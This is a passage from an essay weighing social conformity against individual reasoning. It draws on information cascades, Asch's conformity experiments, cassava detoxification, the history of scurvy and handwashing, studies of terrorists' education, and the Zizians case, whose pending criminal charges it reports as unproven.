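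The third farmer has only true premises and calculates her probabilities correctly. Her reasoning leads her to conform, so reasoning and conforming are not always alternatives. She also knows that the seed may well be the wrong choice. A newcomer who sees 100 farmers plant it and treats each choice as separate evidence would put the odds in its favour at about 400 quadrillion to one, when the correct odds are less than two to one. The newcomer calculates correctly, but from the false premise that the farmers decided independently.

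Someone who trusts their own judgement too much can improve the group's. Suppose the second farmer slightly overrates his own trial and follows it when it disagrees with the first farmer's choice, instead of tossing a coin. If later farmers know this about him, they can infer the results of both trials from the two choices. If the new seed is better, the first two farmers now both plant it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They choose differently with probability 0.48, in which case the third farmer starts afresh, later farmers toss coins as before, and the chance of a correct cascade is 0.63. The overall chance of a correct cascade is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.63 = 0.66, up from 0.63. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give this as an example of a bias that helps others. They also show that a slightly better-informed leader can harm the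 group. If everyone knows that the first farmer's trial is a little more reliable than their own, they all copy her, and the group is right only about 60 per cent of the time. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this problem by having its junior judges vote first.

Cascades are easy to break. Suppose a million farmers have planted the seed, and someone then publishes one trial in which it failed. Even if this trial is no more reliable than any farmer's, it lowers the probability that the seed is better from 63 to 53 per cent. The next farmer whose own trial also failed will refuse the seed. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, an average of ten such public releases per thousand people raises the chance of a correct cascade from 81 to 98 per cent.

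In the danger formula, p × d × u, a cascade therefore has a high p but often a low u, because a little public evidence can reverse it. People must make some choices before that evidence arrives. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients who refused good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

### Asch's lines

People also go along with others against evidence they can see for themselves. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a reference line. Each subject sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch and who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. In those trials, his 123 subjects gave a wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports these figures and cites a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate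 of 25 per cent.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 202 usable subjects and five confederates in each group. The confederates gave wrong answers in six of ten trials. Subjects made errors in 33 per cent of those six trials, and almost none when the confederates answered correctly. In another group, where subjects earned a Swiss franc for each right answer, the error rate was 25 per cent. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not reliably predict conformity, but people who scored higher on openness conformed less.

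The same subjects then answered five political questions aloud. On average, the share who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the confederates had said yes than when they had said no. For example, 72 per cent wanted more power for trade unions after the confederates had said yes, and 29 per cent after they had said no. The questions were mild, and many subjects may not have thought about them before, so the result may not hold for views people care more about.

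Some of Asch's subjects may have reasoned like the third farmer. Several people who judged the lines separately and honestly would almost never all pick the same wrong one, so someone who took the confederates for ordinary subjects had good reason to doubt their own eyes. But the offer of a franc should not make people change an answer they believe, so at least some of the errors in Bern seem to have come from people who knew the right answer and did not want to stand out.

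A 1996 experiment described by Franzen and Mader helps to separate the two motives. Ninety subjects identified people they had seen, after two confederates had given wrong answers, and some could earn $20 by being among the most accurate. The money cut errors on easy questions by about half, to 15 per cent, but made people conform more on hard ones. One would expect this if people go along on easy questions to avoid embarrassment and on hard ones because they think the others may know better. But the sample was small, and results from other studies conflict on whether payment raises or lowers conformity.

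The embarrassed subjects said things they didn't believe, and anyone who takes such statements at face value learns something false. In a cascade, each choice is sincere, even though people's evidence is hidden.

### Small misunderstandings of other people

To learn from what others do, a person has to know something about why they do it. If a neighbour avoids a new food, the neighbour may have heard that it is dangerous or may just be cautious. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) models a large population whose members each start with some private evidence on a question, such as whether a product is safe, and then learn only by watching what randomly chosen people do. They all learn the truth if they know how cautiousness varies in the population, but if they are even slightly wrong about it, they may all become certain of the same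 answer, whatever the truth is.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Let safety run from 0 to 1, and suppose that when everyone believes the safety level is s, a share s of people eat the food. People think that others are a little more alike than they are, so they expect the share to be

0.5 + 1.02 × (s − 0.5)

This is never wrong by more than one percentage point. Suppose the true level is 0.7 and everybody starts out believing it. They expect 70.4 per cent of people to eat the food, but only 70 per cent do, so they conclude that the food is slightly less safe, about 0.696. They then eat slightly less of it, notice that others are doing the same, and revise their belief again. After 35 rounds their belief has fallen to 0.6, and it keeps falling towards 0.5. If the true level were 0.3, their belief would rise to 0.5 instead. People behave exactly as everyone expects only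 at 0.5.

The true safety level affects people's initial beliefs but not their final ones. Over time, people give less weight to their own early evidence and more to the behaviour of others, who are also watching one another. Frick and colleagues call this learning "decoupled" from the truth. A lone learner with an equally small misunderstanding ends up only slightly wrong, because new evidence about the world keeps arriving. The overconfident policymaker also kept getting results that depended on the true circumstance.

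Frick and colleagues built their example of a small mistake to show how extreme the effect can be, but other kinds of small mistake leave people's beliefs loosely related to the truth. They also cite a study of a different family of models, in which people still learn the truth as long as their misunderstandings are small enough. A group is also safer when it has fewer possibilities to tell apart. If people only had to decide whether the food was safe or dangerous, a small enough misunderstanding would do no harm. The theory also assumes that people never find out how the food affected them, which fits health effects that take decades to appear but not a food that makes people ill the same evening.

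### Deferring to experts

Few people can test a vaccine or measure the climate themselves, so they have to rely on others for such questions. In *Bad Beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) says that he thinks they should defer to experts and that even people with badly mistaken beliefs have usually deferred for good reasons. He focuses on beliefs that conflict with those of the relevant experts even though the experts' view, or the evidence for it, is widely available. Many psychologists blame such beliefs on irrationality. Levy compares the believers to a traveller who correctly reads a map from the tourist office but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it. He calls an environment full of misleading sources "epistemically polluted".

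Levy's argument relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about evidence and consists mostly of other people's opinions. For example, undecided voters tend to favour candidates near the top of the ballot. People usually list their best options first, so a voter can reasonably take a high position as a recommendation. In the same way, Levy argues, it makes sense to follow the majority, or successful people, unless there is some reason to distrust them. He thinks laypeople should give little weight to their own reading of the evidence on technical questions, because they risk talking themselves out of something they knew. Scientists are in much the same position outside their specialities. He mentions a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom had spent 60 person-years on a part of the work that the others could not have repeated.

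If Levy is right, many people with bad beliefs are reasoning well from the false premise that their source is reliable. They also got their beliefs by copying, so they are examples of both reasoning from false assumptions and social conformity.

Psychologists such as Dan Kahan explain the same beliefs by motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence less carefully when they like the conclusion. On this view, many American Republicans reject climate science because accepting it would mean more regulation. Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, replies that the experiments behind this view rarely account for whom the subjects already trusted. He argues that someone who trusts people who reject climate science ought to discount evidence from people who accept it. He concedes that no one can yet decisively tell the two explanations apart. Götte and Kozakiewicz's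 experiment suggests that motives matter at least in beliefs about oneself, since their subjects were slower to correct a mistake that flattered them.

Other philosophers, including Quassim Cassam, blame intellectual vices such as gullibility and closed-mindedness. Levy answers that people accept unreliable information because they trust the source, just as others accept reliable information. This explanation is hard to believe for the strangest theories, but Levy doubts that most people who profess those are sincere. He and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories and a seventh they had invented, in which the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who endorsed the raccoon theory also endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 among those who rejected it. More than half of those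 who endorsed the raccoon theory agreed both that the coronavirus did not exist and that 5G networks were spreading it.

This matters for Pizzagate, which Levy uses as an example of a bizarre belief. If many of those who told YouGov that the rumour was true were joking or showing support for their side, they had no belief to act on, and conformity explains less of why they stayed at home. The Australian survey did not cover Pizzagate, though, so it cannot show how many of them were sincere.

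People who are advised to defer to experts must also work out who the experts are. According to Levy, people reasonably prefer sources who seem competent and share their values, and in politics this leads each side to trust its own leaders. Two people can therefore both follow his advice and reach opposite conclusions. People can learn whom to copy when they see the results of copying. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* traces several common habits, such as copying the majority or the successful, to simple learning from rewards. But a person who trusts the wrong source about the climate gets no such feedback.

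Levy accepts that unreliable sources can seem trustworthy to intelligent and careful people. He therefore wants institutions to earn trust and to make it harder for people without expertise to pass as experts. Someone has to decide who the experts are, and everyone who defers to them will share any mistake in that decision. Levy calls the United States in 2026 "a bad case", because people who care more about scoring points than about health run some of its central institutions.

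He is also too quick to treat the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it. That number counts only to the extent that they judged independently, so in a cascade the millionth person adds nothing. A scientific consensus is better evidence than a popular one when scientists publish their data and look for mistakes in one another's work, like farmers who can see each other's trials. When specialists mostly repeat a conclusion they learned from their teachers, as the doctors who rejected handwashing may have done, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

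Discussion can bring out evidence that stays hidden when people copy each other. Levy cites research on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10 per cent of people solve it alone, and about 70 per cent in groups. He adds that groups reason well when their members are defending different conclusions. Asch's groups did not meet this condition, because everyone but the subject gave the same answer and nobody had to give a reason for it.

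## Has reasoning done worse than inherited practice?

Discussion can only bring out evidence that somebody in the group has, but many useful practices work for reasons that nobody in the group knows, a property called *causal opacity*. People can still benefit from such a practice by copying it exactly, but if they look for the purpose of each step, they may drop an important one because they can't see what it does.

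### Cassava

The usual example is cassava, also called manioc, a root that more than 750 million people eat as a staple. Its cells store linamarin, a sugar compound containing cyanide, separately from an enzyme that breaks it down. When an insect or a grater crushes the cells, the two mix and release hydrogen cyanide. The "sweet" varieties are safe to eat once boiled, but the "bitter" ones contain so much of the poison that they need elaborate preparation.

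*Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly bitter cassava even though they have sweet varieties. Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them into bread. The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it kept falling until almost none was left. Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99 per cent of the cyanide.

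Late steps can matter as much as early ones. In one Brazilian way of making cassava flour, the root starts with 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram and still has 149 after grinding and 68 after pressing. Roasting then brings it down to 5, below the international safety limit of 10. The order matters too, because heat destroys the enzyme that breaks down linamarin, the compound that contains the cyanide. A cook who boils a bitter root whole leaves much of the linamarin in place, and gut bacteria can later release the cyanide.

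Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, popularized the example of cassava in *The Secret of Our Success*. In a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, he imagines a self-reliant Tukanoan mother who wonders why she spends a quarter of her day processing cassava. She decides the processing is meant to remove the bitter taste. She tries leaving out steps and finds that a shorter procedure removes the bitterness just as well and gives her more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family develops goitres, nerve damage and paralysed legs.

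Her reasoning is consistent, and she runs an experiment, but she falsely assumes that cassava is safe if it tastes fine and makes nobody sick. Following custom would have protected her family without her having to believe anything about cyanide. Henrich concludes that cultural evolution "is often much smarter than we are", and that natural selection has favoured people who trust inherited practices over their own judgement.

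Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept that culture passes on techniques that no individual would easily invent, but they doubt that people copy them blindly. The laborious early steps obviously remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Only the final wait looks pointless, so they e-mailed Dufour to ask whether it changed the taste. She replied that it gave the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman's bread turned out. The wait was "costly in time, but not effort".

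Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have learned to like this bread because they grew up with it. To test this, they suggest giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the wait. But even an acquired taste would give Henrich's imaginary mother a reason to keep the step, so her family would be safer than he supposes. The practice would still be opaque to her in one respect, because she wouldn't know that the wait removed poison. Taste also seems to guide what the Tukanoans plant. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, found that women choose varieties mainly by the food they intend to make, although the more toxic ones also yield more.

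### People who did drop a step

Henrich also describes a historical test, which The Scholar's Stage's *tradition is smarter than you are* quotes. In the early seventeenth century the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa but not the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and centuries later chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in parts of Africa.

Several facts complicate this comparison. *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* describes "remarkable cultural adaptations" by African farmers, and attributes acute health problems to environmental and social disasters that have left farmers with few options. Many African methods remove about as much cyanide as Amazonian ones. Diet also matters, because the body needs sulphur-rich protein to dispose of cyanide, and many Amazonians get it from fish. When an epidemic of konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs caused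 by cassava, struck Mozambique in 1981, people on the coast, who ate fish, largely escaped it.

Better evidence comes from *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, in which Banea, Poulter and Rosling studied two neighbouring regions of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Women in Bandundu used to soak their cassava roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway brought traders from Kinshasa, who wanted firmer roots that would not break up on the road. Women in a hurry to sell began soaking for only one or two nights, and in the dry season their families often ate the roots meant for sale. Parts of Bandundu had many cases of konzo, but nobody had reported an outbreak in Bas-Zaire, where women treated four nights as the minimum.

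The women in Bandundu knew that short soaking caused vomiting and dizziness within hours, and health workers had told them about the suspected link with konzo. So although their case resembles Henrich's story, they were not misled by a theory. Of the 50 women interviewed, 58 per cent said they took shortcuts to sell more. Taste may have helped the women of Bas-Zaire, since their staple dish requires soft roots, which take more than one night of soaking. Mercier and Morin's account explains this better than blind faith does.

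The effects of changing the process were still hard to predict, as an experiment in one of the affected villages showed. Two local women made flour by three shortcuts. When they soaked roots for one night, pounded them wet and dried the pieces in the sun, the flour contained 26 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. When they soaked the roots for two nights and did the same, it contained 185. The roots soaked for two nights were softer and dried so quickly that the breakdown of linamarin stopped early, while the tougher roots soaked for one night stayed damp and the breakdown continued. Someone taking this shortcut who added a second night of soaking to be safer would have made flour with about seven times as much cyanide. Banea and colleagues thought that advice in such places could be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods."

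People who prepare cassava as their grandmothers did also assume, without saying so, that the roots have not changed since then. Cassava becomes more poisonous in a drought, when hungry people have the least time to prepare it. Cassava flour sold at markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in a normal year and between 100 and 200 in a drought year.

### Is cassava a fair example?

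The blogger Ben Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic*, objects to treating cassava as a warning against reason. Nobody has weighed the poisoning against the hours of work saved or the famines avoided. The Portuguese and Africans who adopted the crop were not committed rationalists, so the example is a comparison between changing something and leaving it alone. It is also a comparison between perhaps a day of untrained thinking and centuries of trial and error, and people chose it because the harm is hard to notice.

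The last objection is the strongest, since a hand-picked case cannot show how often reasoning goes wrong. The point about trade-offs fits Bandundu, where women knowingly took a risk for money, although konzo is permanent and mainly affects women and children.

The commenter DirectedEvolution argues in the reply *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* that cassava poisoning is easy to notice because symptoms can begin within four to six hours. Henrich grants this about acute poisoning, but his argument concerns poisoning that develops slowly. DirectedEvolution also thinks that Amazonians developed their methods by deliberate tinkering and observation, which is plausible for the steps that remove bitterness.

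Another reader of Hoffman's essay imagined Europeans who noticed that local people took great trouble over cassava and inferred from the locals' long experience that the trouble was probably worthwhile. This good reasoning would have led the Europeans to copy the whole procedure. Henrich's imaginary mother leaves out the same evidence when she considers only the visible effects of each step.

Henrich gives other examples of false beliefs that seem useful. The Naskapi of Labrador chose where to hunt by heating a caribou's shoulder blade and reading the cracks as a map. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so hunters do best if they are unpredictable, and the cracks were probably close to random. A hunter who correctly concluded that bones cannot locate caribou might have gone back to his favourite spots and caught less. Henrich gives no figures for Naskapi catches with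 and without the bones. His case is stronger for the Kantu of Borneo, who use bird omens to choose rice plots, which keeps them from all planting where last year's harvest was good. The practice is common where floods threaten the rice and largely absent where farmers irrigate.

Banea and colleagues measured cyanide to tell which ways of making flour were safe, so The Scholar's Stage goes too far when it says that nobody can tell useful customs from the many that may be random leftovers. But failing to find a reason for a custom does not show that it is useless.

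### The wheel experiment

Records seldom show how a traditional technology improved, so Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran an experiment to observe the process, which they published in 2019. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes the set-up. French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two arrangements, with the speed each produced. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did.

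Only two things affect the wheel's time. If the weights are close to the axle, the wheel has a low moment of inertia, so it takes less force to get it spinning. If the weights put the centre of mass high and towards the front at the start, the wheel accelerates better. After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the time to cover the metre from about 29 seconds to about 25. The best possible speed was about 154, so the increase was more than 70 per cent of the possible improvement. The average score on the ten predictions did not rise, and was 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

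In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked and passed it on. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed, though the fifth students did slightly better than those in chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and 6 got one that covered both. The other 18 got something irrelevant.

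Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on questions about inertia than students with no theory, but worse on questions about the centre of mass. The reverse was true of students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass. Both groups probably missed the other factor because they never built the wheels that would have taught them about it. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge, which supports this explanation. A half-true theory thus limited the evidence that could have corrected it, as the overconfident policymaker's false belief did.

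Partial theories didn't make the students' wheels slower, because better use of one factor made up for neglect of the other. Derex and his colleagues expect partial theories to do more harm with something like a bow, which has many more features to get right, but they didn't test this. Six students are also too few to show how much a complete theory helps.

With twelve positions on each of four spokes, there are 20,736 possible wheels, and each student could try five. The experiment shows that people can improve a device without understanding it better, but with so few trials it does not show that understanding would be useless to someone with more time. Olivier Morin called it "very clever and flawlessly executed", but told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. Students mostly kept the centre of mass in the middle or in the quarter of the wheel where it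 helped, so they were already avoiding many bad designs by intuition.

Later work found a larger role for understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheel improved. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, still thinks the evidence favours culture. He cites an earlier experiment in which people built virtual totem poles. Those who could learn from others gained a larger advantage over lone inventors as the task became more complicated.

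### Scurvy

The theories in the wheel experiment did not make the wheels worse. But the British navy lost a working remedy for scurvy partly because of theories about it, as Maciej Cegłowski recounts in his essay *Scott and Scurvy* (2010). Too little vitamin C causes scurvy. Gums swell and bleed, old wounds reopen, and without treatment the patient dies.

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different treatment each, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind still believed that scurvy had several causes, including damp air that blocked perspiration. He also recommended concentrating the juice by heating it, which destroyed most of the vitamin C. The navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, after a successful trial on a long voyage to India, and scurvy almost disappeared from the fleet.

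Many doctors thought that the juice worked because it was acidic. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with more acidic limes, which British colonies in the West Indies could supply. If acid prevents scurvy, the more acidic juice should do at least as well. The inference was reasonable, but its premise was false. Fresh lime juice has only about a quarter as much vitamin C as lemon juice, and contact with air and copper pipes during production destroyed much of that.

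For years hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors reached fresh food before they fell ill. Polar explorers went longer without fresh food, and scurvy crippled a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 although its ships issued lime juice. In the 1890s another expedition split into two groups. The party ashore ate fresh bear meat, took no lime juice, and stayed healthy. The ship's crew ate preserved meat and took the juice, and some of them got scurvy.

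Some doctors concluded that scurvy was a kind of food poisoning caused by bacteria in badly preserved meat, when they could have concluded that the lime juice had lost something. Their theory explained why fresh meat worked and lime juice did not, and an experiment on monkeys seemed to confirm it. Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition also fit the theory, because his men recovered from scurvy when they ate fresh seal. In the winter of 1911, before Scott's last journey, his expedition's surgeon lectured the men on tainted food and on a theory that scurvy was caused by acid poisoning the blood. Doctors had once prescribed lime juice because it was acidic. Scott's second-in-command, Edward Evans, nearly died of scurvy on the way back from the polar plateau.

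Reasoning from a true premise did similar harm at home. Boiling milk kills dangerous germs, so careful parents in the late nineteenth century gave their babies boiled or sterilised milk. Boiling also destroys vitamin C, and some babies from well-off families developed scurvy.

Researchers corrected this error partly by luck. In 1907 two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, were trying to produce a different disease in guinea pigs and accidentally gave them scurvy. Guinea pigs, like people and unlike most animals, cannot make their own vitamin C, so researchers could at last test foods against the disease directly. In 1918 scientists in London used such tests to show that lime juice protected only weakly against scurvy.

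If the navy had kept buying the same lemons and handling them the same way, its ships would have stayed free of scurvy. But sailors following custom had died of scurvy for centuries before a trial established the remedy. The later crews also thought they were following custom, because they took citrus juice daily as their predecessors had. Nobody knew which property of the juice mattered, so nobody could tell that the custom had changed.

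A commenter in the discussion of *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* blames such failures on overconfidence in an existing theory rather than on reason itself. The example is beriberi, a disease caused by too little vitamin B1. In the 1880s Kanehiro Takaki, a doctor in the Japanese navy, suspected that sailors lacked nitrogen, which the body gets from protein. After 169 of the 376 men on a training ship fell ill and 25 died, he sent another ship on the same route with more meat and less white rice. About fifteen men fell ill and none died. Takaki was wrong about nitrogen, but the new diet also contained the vitamin. Army doctors, who thought beriberi was infectious, dismissed his success, saying that ships were easier to keep clean and that soldiers spent more time on damp ground. In the 1904–05 war with Russia, beriberi killed about 27,000 soldiers.

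### Handwashing

Established practice in the maternity wards of the Vienna General Hospital was killing patients. From 1840 the hospital trained medical students in one maternity clinic and midwives in another. Between 1841 and 1846, about 10 per cent of the mothers in the medical students' clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 3.4 per cent in the midwives' clinic.

Ignaz Semmelweis, who became an assistant in the doctors' clinic in 1846, ruled out one explanation after another. Many physicians blamed harmful influences in the air, but both clinics had the same air. Overcrowding could not be the cause, because the midwives' clinic was more crowded. He had the women give birth in a different position and made the priest stop ringing a bell on his way to the dying, but neither change helped.

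In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and the damage in his body looked like that of childbed fever. Doctors and students, unlike midwives, went from autopsies to deliveries. Semmelweis inferred that particles from corpses were poisoning the mothers. Soap left the smell of corpses on the doctors' hands, so in mid-May he ordered them to wash in chlorinated lime, which removed it.

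| Year | Mothers who died in the doctors' clinic | Mothers who died in the midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The death rate among mothers in the doctors' clinic fell from 18.3 per cent in April 1847, the last full month before the order, to 1.2 per cent in July.

Semmelweis's theory that matter from corpses caused the fever was incomplete, as he soon learned from further deaths. That October, doctors examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb before they examined the women in the neighbouring beds, and washed only with soap in between. Eleven of twelve women died, though no corpse was involved. Semmelweis decided that decaying matter from living patients could also cause the fever, and ordered the chlorine wash between examinations. He never learned that bacteria were responsible, and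 his insistence that decaying matter explained every case made it easier for other doctors to dismiss him.

Semmelweis had advantages that Henrich's imaginary mother and the navy's doctors lacked. Childbed fever killed within days, the hospital counted its dead every month, and he could compare the doctors' clinic with the midwives' clinic, where the staff did no autopsies. The other doctors had the same figures, but most kept to their theories and habits.

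The habit that Semmelweis overturned was fairly recent, however. Until 1822 the head of the maternity hospital, Johann Boër, had refused to use corpses in teaching, and about 1.3 per cent of mothers died. His successor made dissection part of the training, on the sensible premise that doctors should study anatomy, and over the next ten years about 5 per cent died. A doctor who had kept to Boër's practice would have prevented most of those deaths, even without knowing why it worked.

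## Do people who act on their beliefs do more harm than people who conform?

Unlike the doctors in Vienna, who harmed their patients without knowing it, most of the people Goetz and Salamon had in mind meant to do what they did. They included terrorists, early Communists and people who went to war for an ideal. The claim is that they acted on beliefs their neighbours only professed. The natural comparison is with people who did terrible things because they were told to or because everyone around them was doing the same.

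### Educated terrorists

In *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, Goetz suggested that radical Islam is Westernised Islam. In his account, a student from a Muslim country learns at a European university to look for logical consistency among beliefs, then applies the habit to the Koran. As evidence he cited an article by Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey on 75 terrorists. According to Goetz, more than half had gone to a Western college and only 9 per cent to a madrassa, an Islamic religious school.

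Neither figure matches the article, *The Madrassa Myth*, which appeared in the New York Times in June 2005. Bergen and Pandey found that 53 per cent of the 75 men behind four major attacks had attended college, in any country. Nine of the 75, or 12 per cent, had attended madrassas. A longer version, *The Madrassa Scapegoat* (2006), covered 79 terrorists and counted Western universities separately. Fifty-four per cent had been to university, and 48 per cent of those had studied in the West, so about a quarter of the 79 had a Western higher education.

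A quarter is still far more than among Muslims in general, so Goetz's point partly holds. But Bergen and Pandey had picked the men behind some of the most damaging attacks on Westerners, and such attacks need people who can get a visa, rent a flat and pass a flying course. The 9/11 Commission reported that al-Qaeda's leaders valued the Hamburg students who became pilots partly because they spoke English and knew how to live in the West. A sample chosen this way would contain many Western graduates even if no university had radicalised anyone. The World Bank's *Economic and Social Inclusion to Prevent Violent Extremism* (2016) covers a broader group, the 3,803 foreign recruits whose entry forms leaked from Islamic State, and found that about a quarter had been to university, whether in the West or elsewhere.

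The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found a stronger pattern in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009). They compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups and could establish what 178 of them had studied. Of those 178, 78 (44 per cent) had studied engineering, three to four times the share expected from the number of engineering students in their countries.

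Gambetta and Hertog considered frustrated careers as one explanation. In countries such as Egypt, engineering degrees were prestigious, but the economy failed to provide jobs to match. Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good work, was the only country where they were not unusually common among the radicals. Frustrated careers can't be the whole explanation, because engineers were also common among the graduates who became violent Islamists in the West, where their prospects were better. So the two sociologists added a second factor, a preference for order and clear answers over ambiguity.

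That second factor resembles Goetz's theory but doesn't fit it well. Mathematics and physics train people in consistent inference at least as thoroughly as engineering does, yet far fewer of their graduates turned up. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Gambetta and Hertog also found engineers among violent right-wing extremists but hardly any on the violent left, where students of the humanities and social sciences were common. If a habit of following arguments to the end made people violent, it should have done so on both sides. People seem instead to have joined movements whose ideas already suited them. A person who dislikes ambiguity may well also reason less than other people, because considering alternatives delays a clear answer.

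Recruitment through friends accounts for much of what remains. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, gathered biographies of 172 members of the movement around al-Qaeda for *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004). About two-thirds of those he had information on were friends with members before they joined, and about 70 per cent joined in a country where they had not grown up. A lonely student abroad makes friends at a mosque, the group becomes more extreme together, and eventually some of them go to a training camp. On this account, the Western university matters mainly because it is far from home, and the young man who joins is conforming to his friends.

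### Zealous converts

Goetz's other evidence was that adult converts are more zealous than people who grew up in a religion. The Pew Research Center compared the two groups of Americans in *The "Zeal of the Convert"* (2009) and found that converts were slightly more zealous. They prayed more, worshipped more often and were surer that God exists, but generally by less than ten percentage points.

The difference is much larger among terrorists. According to estimates in *Converts and Islamist Terrorism* (2016), by Bart Schuurman, Peter Grol and Scott Flower, converts made up 2 to 3 per cent of Muslims in Britain but accounted for 31 per cent of convictions for jihadist terrorism there between 2001 and 2010. So most converts are peaceful and a little more devout than average, but a few are very dangerous.

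If converts were dangerous because they lacked the antibodies in Goetz's theory, we would expect converts as a whole to be noticeably more extreme. A small dangerous minority looks more like the result of self-selection, since some people convert because they already want to fight and a violent movement attracts them to the religion. The figures can't rule out a mixture of the two.

### The Zizians

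Since 2025 the usual example has been a group from the rationalist community around LessWrong. Outsiders call the group the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join that community and later fell out with its leading organisations. Salamon, who co-founded one of those organisations, had tried to keep LaSota out of a training programme, but a committee overruled her. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes the members as young, very bright computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender and the treatment of animals.

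Investigators have linked the group to six deaths.

| Date and place | Who died | The criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member, whom the landlord Curtis Lind shot during what he described as an attack on him | Two members face charges over the attack; their trial is due to start in January 2027 |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026; she denies any part in it |
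| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Prosecutors have charged another associate with murder |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member, whom another agent shot | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face execution |

All the murder charges appear to have still been pending in November 2026, so the courts have not yet established who killed whom or why. When the Pennsylvania prosecutor announced the charges against Zajko, he acknowledged that there was still no "smoking gun" (Barmann, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*, 2026). He also said that she had not acted alone (ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. Youngblut's lawyer complained in July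 that prosecutors had handed over only limited evidence in 18 months (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026).

Nobody had charged LaSota with any of the killings. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive and state charges over guns, drugs and trespassing, and that she will represent herself in the federal case. Authorities call her the group's leader, but her lawyers say she rejects the name Zizian and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

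The group's published ideas do contain a chain of reasoning. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory, in which a person chooses as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way and for anyone predicting the choice. For example, a blackmailer who can foresee that someone will never pay gains nothing by threatening them, so it can be wise to be a person who never pays, even when paying would be cheaper at the time. LaSota's circle took this style of argument as a reason to resolutely oppose whatever they considered wrong. They considered many things wrong, including eating meat.

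Extending the argument for refusing blackmail to ordinary conflict requires another premise, that the opponent can foresee the refusal. A landlord who wants his rent usually can't, and neither can an officer who stops a car. The refusal then deters nobody, and the person who refuses still faces the consequences of the fight. Someone could accept all of the decision theory and still go badly wrong here without noticing the added premise.

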